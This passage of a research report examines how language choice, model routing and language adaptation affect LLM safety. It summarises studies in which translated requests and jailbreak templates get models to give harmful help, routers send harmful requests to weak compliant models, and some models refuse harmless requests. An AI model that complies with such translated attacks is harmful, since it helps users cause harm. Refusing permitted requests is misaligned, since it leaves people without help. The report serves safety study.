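The separate safety settings could also make protection uneven. An operator might include a jailbreak check in the rule for general questions, then add a rule that sends Swahili to a specialist model and forget to include the check there. Swahili requests would then skip the check. These last two problems follow from the design, but how often they occur in practice is unknown.

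### Where harmful requests went in the DSC benchmark

Kassem and colleagues tested where trained routers send harmful requests. Their DSC benchmark (for "diverse, simple and categorised") has about 3,000 requests, including coding problems, arithmetic, translation, factual questions, everyday instructions and messages with personal information. It also has 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that researchers use to test whether models refuse such requests.

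Many of the harmless tasks are deliberately easy enough for a weak model to answer as well as a strong one, so a router that judged difficulty well would send them to the cheaper, weak model. The matrix-factorisation router instead sent all the simple coding problems and sums to GPT-4o, the strong model. It appeared to choose by topic, as a router with one flat decision boundary easily could. Changing the threshold also shifted whole topics. In one part of the benchmark, the share of maths questions sent to the strong model fell from 100% to zero between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8.

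The open routers came from the RouteLLM project, and in the safety tests they chose between GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, a small French model from 2023. Kassem and colleagues also tested two Bedrock routers. One chose between the 8B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the other between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the share of requests each router sent to its strong model.

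| Router | Simple coding problems | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 8% |
| Causal LLM | 92% | 48% |
| Random choice, for comparison | 57% | 50% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 32% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 30% | 10% |

The first two routers therefore did nearly the opposite of what an operator would want. They used the more expensive strong model for problems that the weak model could solve, and sent the weak model nearly all the requests that should have been refused.

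How much harm this does depends on the weak model. Mistral 7B complied with every harmful request, while GPT-4o, the strong model, complied with none of them in their plain form. A product with the matrix-factorisation router would therefore have complied with about 96% of these requests, and one with the causal LLM router with about 52%. However, GPT-4o complied with 60% of the requests under the most effective attack in the study.

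The Bedrock figures are harder to interpret because Kassem and colleagues didn't report how often the Llama and Claude models complied. If Claude 3 Haiku refused these requests as reliably as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending it 90% of them would have done little damage.

The open routers' training data probably explain their behaviour. Kassem and colleagues searched the data for the examples most similar to each harmful request. Of the 48 harmful requests that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled training examples. The link between the training data and the routing decision was weaker for ordinary requests.

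Voting on Chatbot Arena could have produced this pattern. Someone who asks for something harmful, and gets a refusal from one model and an answer from the other, may well vote for the answer. Strong models at the time often had more safety training, so they would lose many of these contests. The router would then learn that the weak model wins the vote on harmful requests. Kassem and colleagues raise the possibility of data tampering, but ordinary voting would be enough to produce the pattern. An operator could test this explanation by removing such votes, or by counting a proper refusal as a win, and retraining the router.

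Routing decisions can also be manipulated by people who want a particular model to answer.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Four per cent of 50 requests is two requests, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 13%. A chart in the same paper gives the share for plain harmful requests as 2%, and 69.3% can't be a share of 50 whole requests, so the reported figures aren't fully consistent. The causal LLM's 48% is about what tossing a coin would produce. But the gap between 4% and 100% is far too large for chance or a small inconsistency to explain.

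The models are also old. The Bedrock feature covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 when it became generally available in April 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Intelligent Prompt Routing is now generally available* (2025). Microsoft says a newer version of its router can choose among models from several companies, including GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. A current weak model may refuse most of what Mistral 7B answered. But the flaw in the routers could persist, because a router trained on votes for the more obliging answer would still favour whichever model refuses less.

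Kassem and colleagues didn't compare the same harmful request in different languages, so their study can't show whether a Swahili version would be more or less likely to reach the weak model. The router learned from English examples to send harmful requests to the weak model. If that doesn't carry over to Swahili, it might choose the strong one. The three open routers sent 94% to 100% of translation requests to GPT-4o, and some of those requests contained text in other languages. But the router might instead treat Swahili as a sign of casual conversation and choose the weak model almost every time. Testing this would require translating the 50 requests, running each version through the same router at the same threshold, and recording which model answered.

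## Does a single model refuse equally well in every language?

Researchers have often run this kind of translation test on single models to measure the within-model gap. Studies from 2023 found that harmful answers were more common in languages with little training text. A much larger study from 2026 found that pattern in some models and the reverse in others. Of its 61 model configurations, 22 were least safe in English.

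### The first measurements

In 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful requests in the DSC benchmark. The researchers translated each request into twelve languages with Google Translate, then sorted GPT-4's answers into harmful help, refusals and unclear responses. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | Harmful help | Refusal | Unclear |
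|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 79% is higher than any of these because a request counts as successful if GPT-4 gave harmful help in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the first four rows). It measures the risk from an attacker who can try all four. For someone who speaks only Zulu, the rate is 53%.

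GPT-4 refused about as rarely in Guarani as in Zulu, but it gave harmful help less than a third as often in Guarani. Two thirds of its Guarani answers were unclear because it repeated phrases, translated the request instead of answering it, or misread it, for example by mistaking a computer script for a theatre script. The lower rate of harmful help in Guarani was therefore due more to GPT-4's weak Guarani than to its safety training.

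*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, also from 2023, tested accidental exposure and deliberate attack separately. Native speakers translated 315 harmful requests into nine languages to create a test set called MultiJail. The researchers first gave the requests to ChatGPT and GPT-4 unchanged, as an ordinary user might, and then added a jailbreak instruction in English.

With the plain requests, ChatGPT's unsafe response rate was 14.9% in the low-resource languages and 4.3% in the high-resource ones. GPT-4's rates were 10.2% and 3.6%. The paper summarizes this as about three times the likelihood of harm, but its high-resource group excludes English. In English, the rates were 0.63% for ChatGPT and 0.95% for GPT-4, so the low-resource rates were about 24 and 11 times as high.

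Language made less relative difference once the researchers added the jailbreak. ChatGPT then gave unsafe responses 72.1% of the time in English and 80.9% of the time on average in the other nine languages. GPT-4's rates were 28.3% and 40.7%. The jailbreak had already overcome most of ChatGPT's refusals in English, so few remained for a change of language to weaken.

### Separating the causes of a harmful answer

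An unsafe response rate combines failures that have different causes. If a model gives a harmful answer in Swahili, the model may be unsafe in every language or only in Swahili, or the request may be one that most models handle badly. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They tested 16 models from five families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, and DeepSeek. Most were small, fast versions rather than the companies' strongest models.

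The researchers ran each model at up to four levels of randomness, for a total of 61 configurations. They sent every configuration each MultiJail request ten times in each of ten languages, collecting 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 300, its grades agreed with one human evaluator's 93% of the time and with another's 97%.

The method, item response theory, comes from exams, where a student's chance of getting a question right depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty. Here a model takes the place of the student, and a safe response counts as a right answer:

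P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

- θ is the model's general safety, measured in English.
- δ is how much that model's safety changes in the language of the request. A negative value means it is less safe than in English.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the difficulty that the language adds for every model and every request.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this particular language.
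- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. As in the router formula, σ turns any number into a probability.

The table uses invented numbers. The request has α = 2 and β = −0.5, and Swahili adds γ = 0.2. Model A has θ = 1.0 and is weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.3), while model B has θ = −0.4 and is stronger in Swahili (δ = 0.5).

| Case | Calculation inside σ | Chance of a safe response |
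|---|---|---|
| Model A, English | 2 × (1.0 − (−0.5)) = 3.0 | 95% |
| Model A, Swahili, τ = 0 | 2 × (0.7 − (−0.3)) = 2.0 | 88% |
| Model A, Swahili, τ = 0.8 | 2 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4 | 60% |
| Model B, English | 2 × (−0.4 − (−0.5)) = 0.2 | 55% |
| Model B, Swahili, τ = 0 | 2 × (0.1 − (−0.3)) = 0.8 | 69% |

Model A behaves as the 2023 studies would predict. Its third row shows that one request can be much more dangerous in Swahili than the language's average suggests, perhaps because the wording sounds less threatening there. Model B is safer in Swahili than in English, but less safe than model A in both languages when τ is zero.

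The formula needs a reference point, because a poor result in Swahili could otherwise count towards γ, δ or τ. Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 requests that seemed most consistent across languages and held τ close to zero for them. In simulations, this selection worked well when equal numbers of requests were harder and easier in the other language, but it did worse than random choice when half of all requests were harder and none were easier. Estimates of how much of a poor result comes from the language and how much from the request are therefore less certain than the raw unsafe response rates.

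### English is sometimes the least safe language

The raw rates varied greatly between model families. For each family, the table gives the range of its configurations' average rates across all ten languages and the number of configurations that did worst in English.

| Family | Configurations | Unsafe response rate | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
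| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

The GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would suggest, but Grok did worse in English than in either. Its unsafe response rate was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. In 2023, ChatGPT had answered 28% of the same requests harmfully in Bengali. The gap between English and Bengali was widest in the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first, where the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. The reasoning versions also did worse in English, but their rates were much lower, at 10.0% and 6.8%.

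A failure to understand the requests doesn't seem to explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's answers for incomprehension and found a rate of 2.2%. The highest rate, in Javanese, was about 4%. Removing those answers changed the unsafe response rates by less than one percentage point, and English still had the highest unsafe rate.

That check could detect only obvious failures, such as Grok asking for a translation. Its instructions counted any refusal as genuine, along with any answer that engaged with the content. If Grok misread a request and answered a different question, the answer would usually have passed. The audit makes it unlikely that Grok couldn't read Bengali, but it can't show that Grok understood each request correctly.

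Counting configurations also overstates how many separate models showed the reversal. Grok's 16 configurations came from four models, and DeepSeek's four came from one. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis counting each model once, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English, almost the same proportion as before.

XSafety is another set of harmful requests, which its creators translated with Google Translate. On it, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, but they were not the same ones as on MultiJail. Eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok configurations showed the reversal. The reversal therefore isn't specific to MultiJail, though which models show it depends partly on the requests.

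These results weaken the general rule that a model is less safe in languages with less training text. The rule still describes many models, and fits GPT-4 in 2023 well. But nobody can infer how safe a model is in Swahili from how much Swahili text exists, or even assume that it is safest in English.

### What averages hide

When Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe response rate of any language, because Grok's high English rates outweighed the smaller differences in the other models. But 39 of the configurations did worse in at least one other language than in English.

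In the example of the two invented models above, model A's unsafe response rate rises from about 5% in English to 12% in Swahili, while model B's falls from 45% to 31%. The average of the two falls from 25% to about 21%. A company that used model A and read only the average would believe its Swahili speakers were slightly safer than its English speakers, when they were more than twice as likely to get a harmful answer.

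Averages over requests also hide differences between them, so a model could have a good overall score in Javanese and still do badly on one kind of danger. Even after the formula adjusted for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were notably harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The most extreme cases often involved physical harms such as theft and weapons, while requests about discrimination tended to vary less between languages.

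Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these request-by-request gaps, although a few bad translations had large effects. In Bengali, a question about hot-wiring a car became one about warming a car up. More than half of the responses to the Bengali version counted as unsafe, even though it was no longer about theft. Native speakers rated 945 of the MultiJail translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable or serious problems in 11%.

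Some good translations also changed how a request came across. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfect translations with unusually large gaps and found that 12 contained either less threatening wording or a concept foreign to the culture. The original English set has flaws too. GPT-5.2 classified 45 of its 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. One of these was about how to protect a credit card from criminals, and a model would have gotten credit for safety by refusing it.

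Zhang and colleagues found that low-resource languages had more requests to which the same configuration responded safely on some attempts and unsafely on others. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request one time in ten. A tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the problem, while a user who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, if the answers are independent. Testing each request once can still estimate the average rate of harmful answers, but it can't show which requests get inconsistent responses.

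### Harmful requests to a model that can use tools

The studies so far looked only at what a model wrote. Many models can now also take actions such as opening a web page, which gives them an earlier point at which to refuse a harmful request. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested ten models at both points, using 296 harmful requests that each included the address of a page that would help with the task. A model could decline to open the page, or open it and then refuse to help. The researchers call the decision to open the page "tool admission".

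On average, the models opened the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the six other languages: Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Every model's average was higher in those languages than in English, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 21.3% in English to 77.4% in Igbo, although its rate in Chinese was 23.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 39.5% in English to 100% in both Lao and Haitian Creole. The rate for Google's Gemma 4 31B hardly changed in most languages.

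The four closed models (those whose developers don't release the weights) were much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo than in English. They opened the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. To check whether the models opened more pages of every kind when the request wasn't in English, Nawal and colleagues replaced the harmful requests with harmless ones that asked for a summary. The closed models opened the page for about 95% of these in both languages.

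Mistranslation doesn't explain much of the increase either. For the Igbo translations that passed the strictest check, admission was 23.3 points higher than in English, compared with 27.5 points for all the Igbo translations. The effect also appeared when the four closed models received no web address and had to decide whether to look something up. They looked something up for 14.9% of the harmful requests in English and for 23.9% to 57.9% in the other languages.

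Once the closed models had opened the page, they gave harmful answers 46.5% of the time in English, 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages. Counting both steps, opening the page and answering, 17.7% of requests in English ended in a harmful answer, compared with between 28.2% and 55.3% in the other languages. The gap isn't limited to languages with little training data, since Chinese and Hindi have plenty of text on the web.

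The language of the page made little difference when the request stayed in English, but the language of the answer mattered more. When the researchers required the closed models to reply in the language of the page, harmful answers rose from 50.3% to 57.4%, mostly because of Chinese and Hindi. In a separate test, they translated the system prompt and the tool descriptions as well as the request, and the rate at which harmful requests got through rose by a further 5.8 to 12.1 points. An operator who carefully localises a product could therefore widen its safety gap without changing the model.

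Several of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. In the AfriGuard tests, GPT-5.6 Luna did almost as well in African languages as in English. But those tests scored written answers, so they don't show whether Luna would open more pages for harmful requests in Igbo than in English.

### Why the gap exists

Training explains part of the difference between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tested this by training models on pairs of better and worse answers. Safety training in English alone wasn't enough to make the models safe in other European languages, even for the kinds of harm the English examples covered.

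This doesn't easily explain why Grok was safest in Bengali, a language in which it had probably seen few examples of refusal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances between helpfulness and safety. If xAI trained Grok, mainly in English, to answer more freely, that training might also have carried over poorly to Bengali and left the model more cautious there. There is no direct evidence for this yet.

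Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside models that become less safe outside English. The model may fail to identify a request as harmful, or it may contain enough information to identify the harm but not use it to refuse. Both faults can produce the same harmful answer.

#### Evidence from inside the models

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the second explanation. They studied three small open models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

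The researchers then looked at the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a request. They averaged the activations for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v, that points from harmless towards harmful. They scored each new request by how far its activations, h(x), lie along that direction:

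s(x) = h(x) · v

The score still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall. For example, a model might tend to refuse when the score is above 5. If harmful requests average 7 in English and 4 in Khmer, and harmless ones average 1 in both, the score can separate harmful from harmless Khmer requests quite well even though most of the harmful ones fall below 5.

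When Aziz and colleagues removed the direction from the models' activations, refusals in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in one model and to below 15% in the other two. Adding more of it often raised refusals in low-resource languages. The direction that the score measures therefore affects whether a model refuses.

It is harder to show that the models understood the requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the score might partly reflect alarming words or topics. A model could react to the Khmer word for "bomb" without distinguishing a request to build one from a question about a film. AfriGuard avoids some of this problem by pairing safe and unsafe requests about the same situation. On those requests, the models that were better at spotting unsafe intent often dropped more from English to the African languages, which suggests that recognition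 itself is worse in those languages.

The overall averages also hide differences in refusal rates between individual languages. In Swahili, Gemma 2 9B refused 86.2% of harmful requests and 1.0% of harmless ones, while Llama 3.1 8B refused 38.6% and 0.8%. Both models distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but Llama failed to refuse most of the harmful ones. In Yoruba and Amharic, Qwen2.5 7B's refusals had almost nothing to do with whether a request was harmful. It refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and about 5% of each in Amharic.

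Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that internal signals of harmful requests were weaker in some languages with very little text. A Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A measure of how cleanly its activations separate harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.356 in English to 0.169 in Belarusian and below 0.09 in the other three languages.

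Adding the English refusal direction cut failures in Belarusian to about 1%, but in Bashkir and Tajik the model still failed to refuse more than 40% of harmful requests. The Belarusian result fits a signal that exists but is too weak to trigger refusal. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model may lack a signal clear enough to strengthen.

Ivanova counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a failure, so these failure rates include harmless answers. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the requests but gave harmful answers to only about 16%. The difference could be larger in Tajik or Bashkir, where the model may give more useless answers.

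*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and major Indian languages. It found that the direction linked to detecting harm and the direction linked to refusing were at right angles in every layer, so a change along one doesn't automatically cause a change along the other. A model could therefore plausibly detect harm without refusing, though the finding doesn't show how often that happens.

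#### Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, make a similar argument about four African languages: Hausa, Swahili, Amharic and Twi. Native speakers corrected literal translations of harmful requests, then wrote second versions that fitted the local culture. The researchers tested how much of the refusal signal in English also appeared in the other languages:

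retained signal = 100 × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

Here r_en is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests in English, and r_ℓ is the same difference in the other language. For Swahili in a Llama model, the numerator was 4.73 and the denominator 17.32, so 27% of the signal remained. That was by far the best result. Nearly every other figure was below 10%, and some were negative, including those for Swahili in Mistral and Qwen2.5.

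By contrast, the literal and local versions of the requests produced very similar activations. Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models represent the harmful concepts but don't pass them on to the mechanism that produces refusals.

The similarity is weak evidence of understanding, though. The two versions were in the same language, came from the same original requests and probably shared many words, so a model that recognised only the language and some of the vocabulary could also have produced similar activations.

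The researchers' reading of the answers suggests that the models often didn't understand the requests. Native speakers found that Mistral's comprehension was weak in all four languages. AfriqueQwen, an adapted model, was better in Hausa and Swahili but weak in Twi, where it copied requests and inserted unrelated Bible verses. Qwen2.5 drifted from Twi into French, Wolof and Yoruba, and it produced badly corrupted Amharic script. In one Swahili example, Mistral fluently complied with a harmful request, so it seems to have understood the request and still not refused, but one example can't show how common that is.

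Oppong and colleagues also estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of beginning an answer with a standard refusal phrase. That estimate wouldn't have included refusals in unusual words or in the wrong language. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The evidence fits their explanation for some of the Swahili and Hausa answers, but poor comprehension explains the Amharic and Twi results at least as well.

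#### Testing whether the models understood

In the tool study, Nawal and colleagues tested this more directly by asking the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English. In the four lower-resource languages, they identified between 10.0% and 48.4%, while the larger open models and the closed models identified between 60.1% and 94.7%.

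Poor comprehension often made the small models look safer. When they had to answer in Igbo or Swahili, only 17.9% of the non-harmful answers that the researchers checked were real refusals. In another 79.2%, the model gave the language as the reason for not answering or failed to produce a usable answer. For the closed models, 81.3% of non-harmful answers in Igbo and 90.9% in Swahili were real refusals.

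Nawal and colleagues then compared requests that the small models had understood with those they hadn't, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. For the understood requests, the rate of harmful answers was about the same in English (67.9%) and the lower-resource languages (71.0%). For the others, it fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the lower-resource languages. Misunderstanding therefore reduced the number of harmful answers, even though it may have led the models to open more pages.

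The closed models understood far more of the requests but still became less safe outside English. Among requests for which they had opened the page in English, they gave harmful answers 45.2% of the time in English and between 66.0% and 83.9% in the other languages. Misunderstanding can't easily explain a rise that large, because a model usually has to understand a request fairly well to give useful help with it.

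The explanation that models understand harmful requests but don't refuse them is most convincing for the more capable models, and for small models in languages they handle reasonably well. Failure to understand explains more of small models' behavior in languages such as Amharic, Twi and Igbo. The comprehension test and the harmful answers came from separate runs, so a model may have understood a request in one run and misread it in the other. AI systems judged the answers in Igbo and Swahili, without checks by native speakers.

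## How much do the candidate models differ within one language?

Switching models can change how safe the answers are more than switching languages does. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri put the same requests to ten models in 12 South Asian languages, and the share of safe answers ranged from 5% to 84% depending on the model. The standard deviation between models was about 25 percentage points, compared with at most 14 points between languages within any one model.

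### Ten models in 12 South Asian languages

The researchers wrote 500 requests about subjects such as caste, religion, politics and health, and native speakers translated them into every language. Each model therefore gave 6,000 answers. GPT-4o sorted them into four classes:

- **Safe:** the answer is accurate and harmless, or declines appropriately.
- **Unsafe:** the answer is harmful, offensive, misleading or factually wrong.
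- **Refusal:** the model clearly declines and adds nothing unsafe.
- **Ambiguous:** the answer is vague, incomplete or contradicts itself.

| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7% | 1.0% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 | 78.7% | 5.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4% | 2.6% | 27.1% | 10.0% |
| Cohere Command A | 59.2% | 12.9% | 8.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.5% | 20.7% | 16.1% | 4.7% |
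| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.9% | 7.6% | 22.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 8.7% | 22.7% | 12.2% |
| Cohere Command R | 33.8% | 33.5% | 11.2% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 12.9% | 45.5% | 35.3% | 6.4% |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 4.6% | 49.5% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini gave similar shares of safe answers, but GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers eight times as often, while Claude refused more. An operator who looked only at the share of safe answers would miss this difference. Some of Claude's refusals were probably needless, because a quarter of the requests were harmless.

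Some models gave many unsafe answers and also refused many harmless requests. Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers to nearly half of all requests, yet it refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. Qwen1.5 7B refused 33.6% of harmless requests in Hindi. Even Llama 4, one of the better models overall, refused 23.2% of harmless requests in Telugu.

The gap between 84% and 5% is larger than most operators would face today. The two weakest models are small and old, and they probably handled several of the languages poorly. Factual mistakes also counted as unsafe, so an answer that got a fact wrong in Odia could be marked unsafe even if it helped no one do harm. Without the bottom three models, the unsafe share still ranges from 1% to 21%.

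The ranking at the top is also uncertain. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri reviewed 400 answers and found 33 unsafe ones that GPT-4o had labelled safe, an error rate of about 8%, so Grok-3's true unsafe share could be several times the measured 1%. On MultiJail, Grok had the highest unsafe response rates. MultiJail consists mainly of requests for harmful help, whereas the South Asian set includes many provocative claims and ordinary questions, which a model that gives long, accurate answers can handle safely. An operator comparing Grok with Claude could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

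### Kazakh, Russian, Bulgarian and German

*Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 models on requests adapted to Kazakhstan, where many people speak both Kazakh and Russian. It used 3,786 requests in Kazakh and 4,383 in Russian, about a third of them harmless but alarmingly worded. Refusals counted as safe responses.

In Kazakh, the share of safe answers ranged from 72.4% for Aya 101, a model trained for many languages, to 96.5% for Claude. A Kazakh speaker sent to Aya instead of Claude would have been about eight times as likely to get an unsafe answer. The range in Russian was narrower, from 78.0% for the Kazakh-centred KazLLM 8B to 93.6% for YandexGPT, a Russian model.

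Claude and Llama 3.1 70B differed widely when requests mixed Kazakh and Russian in one sentence, as people in Kazakhstan often do. Out of 500 such requests, Claude gave 16 unsafe answers and Llama gave 86. For the same requests in Russian alone, the figures were 22 and 34. Language identification tools are less reliable on mixed sentences, so a router would be least predictable on requests where the choice of model mattered a great deal.

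*Schützen* (2026) found much smaller differences in Bulgarian and German. Twelve models answered 3,978 requests in each language, and 22 of the 24 scores were above 95% safe. The two exceptions were Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that scored 90.9% in Bulgarian but 98.8% in German, and LLäMmlein 7B, which scored 84.6% in German. LLäMmlein's developers trained it from scratch on German alone, so its score is evidence about small local models but not about adapted versions of existing models. It gave unsafe answers to 29% of requests in its worst category of general risk, compared with 1% of questions on sensitive German topics.

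Several models may have reached 99% partly because the grader, Llama Guard 3, was poor at finding unsafe answers. The researchers checked it against human annotators and averaged the share of safe answers and the share of unsafe answers that it classified correctly. That average was 52.5% in Bulgarian and 57.4% in German, while a grader that called everything safe would score 50%. Llama Guard must therefore have missed most of the unsafe answers in the checked sample. The published scores imply that people judged roughly a tenth of the Bulgarian answers in that sample unsafe.

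### Why adapting a model can weaken its refusals

A company that wants good Thai or Indonesian will often consider a model that someone has adapted from a general one. The developer takes an existing model and trains it further on a large amount of text in the new language. Each training step changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error in predicting that text. The same step can increase its error on examples of proper refusals:

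change in L_safe ≈ −η (∇L_safe · ∇L_text)

L_text is the prediction error on the new text, and L_safe is the error on the refusal examples. Each gradient, ∇L, measures how strongly that error responds to each parameter, and η is the step size. If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product in brackets is negative and the error on refusals rises. Ordinary Thai newspaper articles contain no refusals that would correct this, so the damage can build up even though the text is harmless.

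Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that further training on harmless data could weaken a model's safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites their work and treats this loss of safety as a structural property of fine-tuning that doesn't require bad data.

Two other causes can add to the loss. After training on the new language, a developer usually teaches the model to follow instructions, and that stage may include few examples of refusal. Local developers also tend to build on small models, which cost less to train and may have weaker safeguards from the start.

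The clearest evidence comes from comparing adapted models with the ones their developers started from. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with two adaptations of it, Typhoon for Thai and a model from AI Sweden for the Nordic languages. The study combined ten harmful requests with 75 jailbreak templates to make 750 attacks. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) sent about 2,000 risky requests in Indonesian, without jailbreaks, to Gemma 2 9B and to a Sahabat-AI model built on it.

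| Original model | Adapted model | Test | Unsafe, original | Unsafe, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Typhoon (Thai) | Jailbreaks | 15.6% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | AI Sweden's Nordic model | Jailbreaks | 15.6% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Sahabat-AI (Indonesian) | Plain requests | 5.2% | 19.3% |

The Indonesian result is more useful for routing decisions, because it tests both models in the language the adaptation was for. The published jailbreak prompts are in English, so Typhoon might behave differently in Thai, and they are built from only ten underlying requests. Without the jailbreak templates, Llama 3 complied with none of the ten, Typhoon with one and the Nordic model with five.

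Models that haven't been adapted can also be weak. Ministral 8B, a general model from the French company Mistral, complied with 73.6% of the same jailbreak attacks, slightly more than the Nordic model. Mistral's much larger 123B model complied with 56.8%.

Chae and colleagues also measured what users gained from the adapted models. Native speakers rated the fluency of Typhoon's Thai answers 3.0 out of 5 and Llama 3's only 1.0, which is a real reason to send Thai speakers to Typhoon. But Typhoon scored slightly lower than Llama 3 on a Thai exam (45.8% correct versus 47.1%). The Nordic model was less fluent in Norwegian than Llama 3 and no better on the Norwegian questions. The fluency scores are rough because the study had only 15 human evaluators across six languages.

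The comparison is harder in Indonesia's regional languages. Azmi and colleagues found that Sahabat-AI gave unsafe answers to 26.6% of requests in Javanese and 34.8% in Sundanese. They didn't test Gemma 2 in those languages because it doesn't support them, so it's unclear how much the adaptation contributed to these rates. GPT-4o, which supports both languages, had rates of 11.0% and 11.6%.

A further experiment suggests that a shortage of safety examples explains much of the weakness. Azmi and colleagues took Sailor2, which is built for South-East Asian languages and had the highest unsafe rate in their test, and trained it briefly on 2,014 risky requests with safe answers, all in formal Indonesian. Out of 500 test requests, unsafe answers fell from 201 to 35 in formal Indonesian and from 196 to 45 in Javanese. Scores on general Indonesian tests hardly changed. The researchers didn't check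 whether the retrained model refused harmless requests more often, so part of the improvement could have come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

### Local models that do better

Some adapted models are as safe as general ones, or safer. SeaLLMs v3 7B, another South-East Asian model in the Indonesian test, gave unsafe answers to 8.5% of requests, compared with 11.6% for GPT-4o. In Kazakh, the local model Sherkala 8B gave safe answers 87.1% of the time, while KazLLM 8B, a local model of the same size, did so 74.8% of the time. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.9%. An operator therefore learns little about a model's safety from knowing that it is local.

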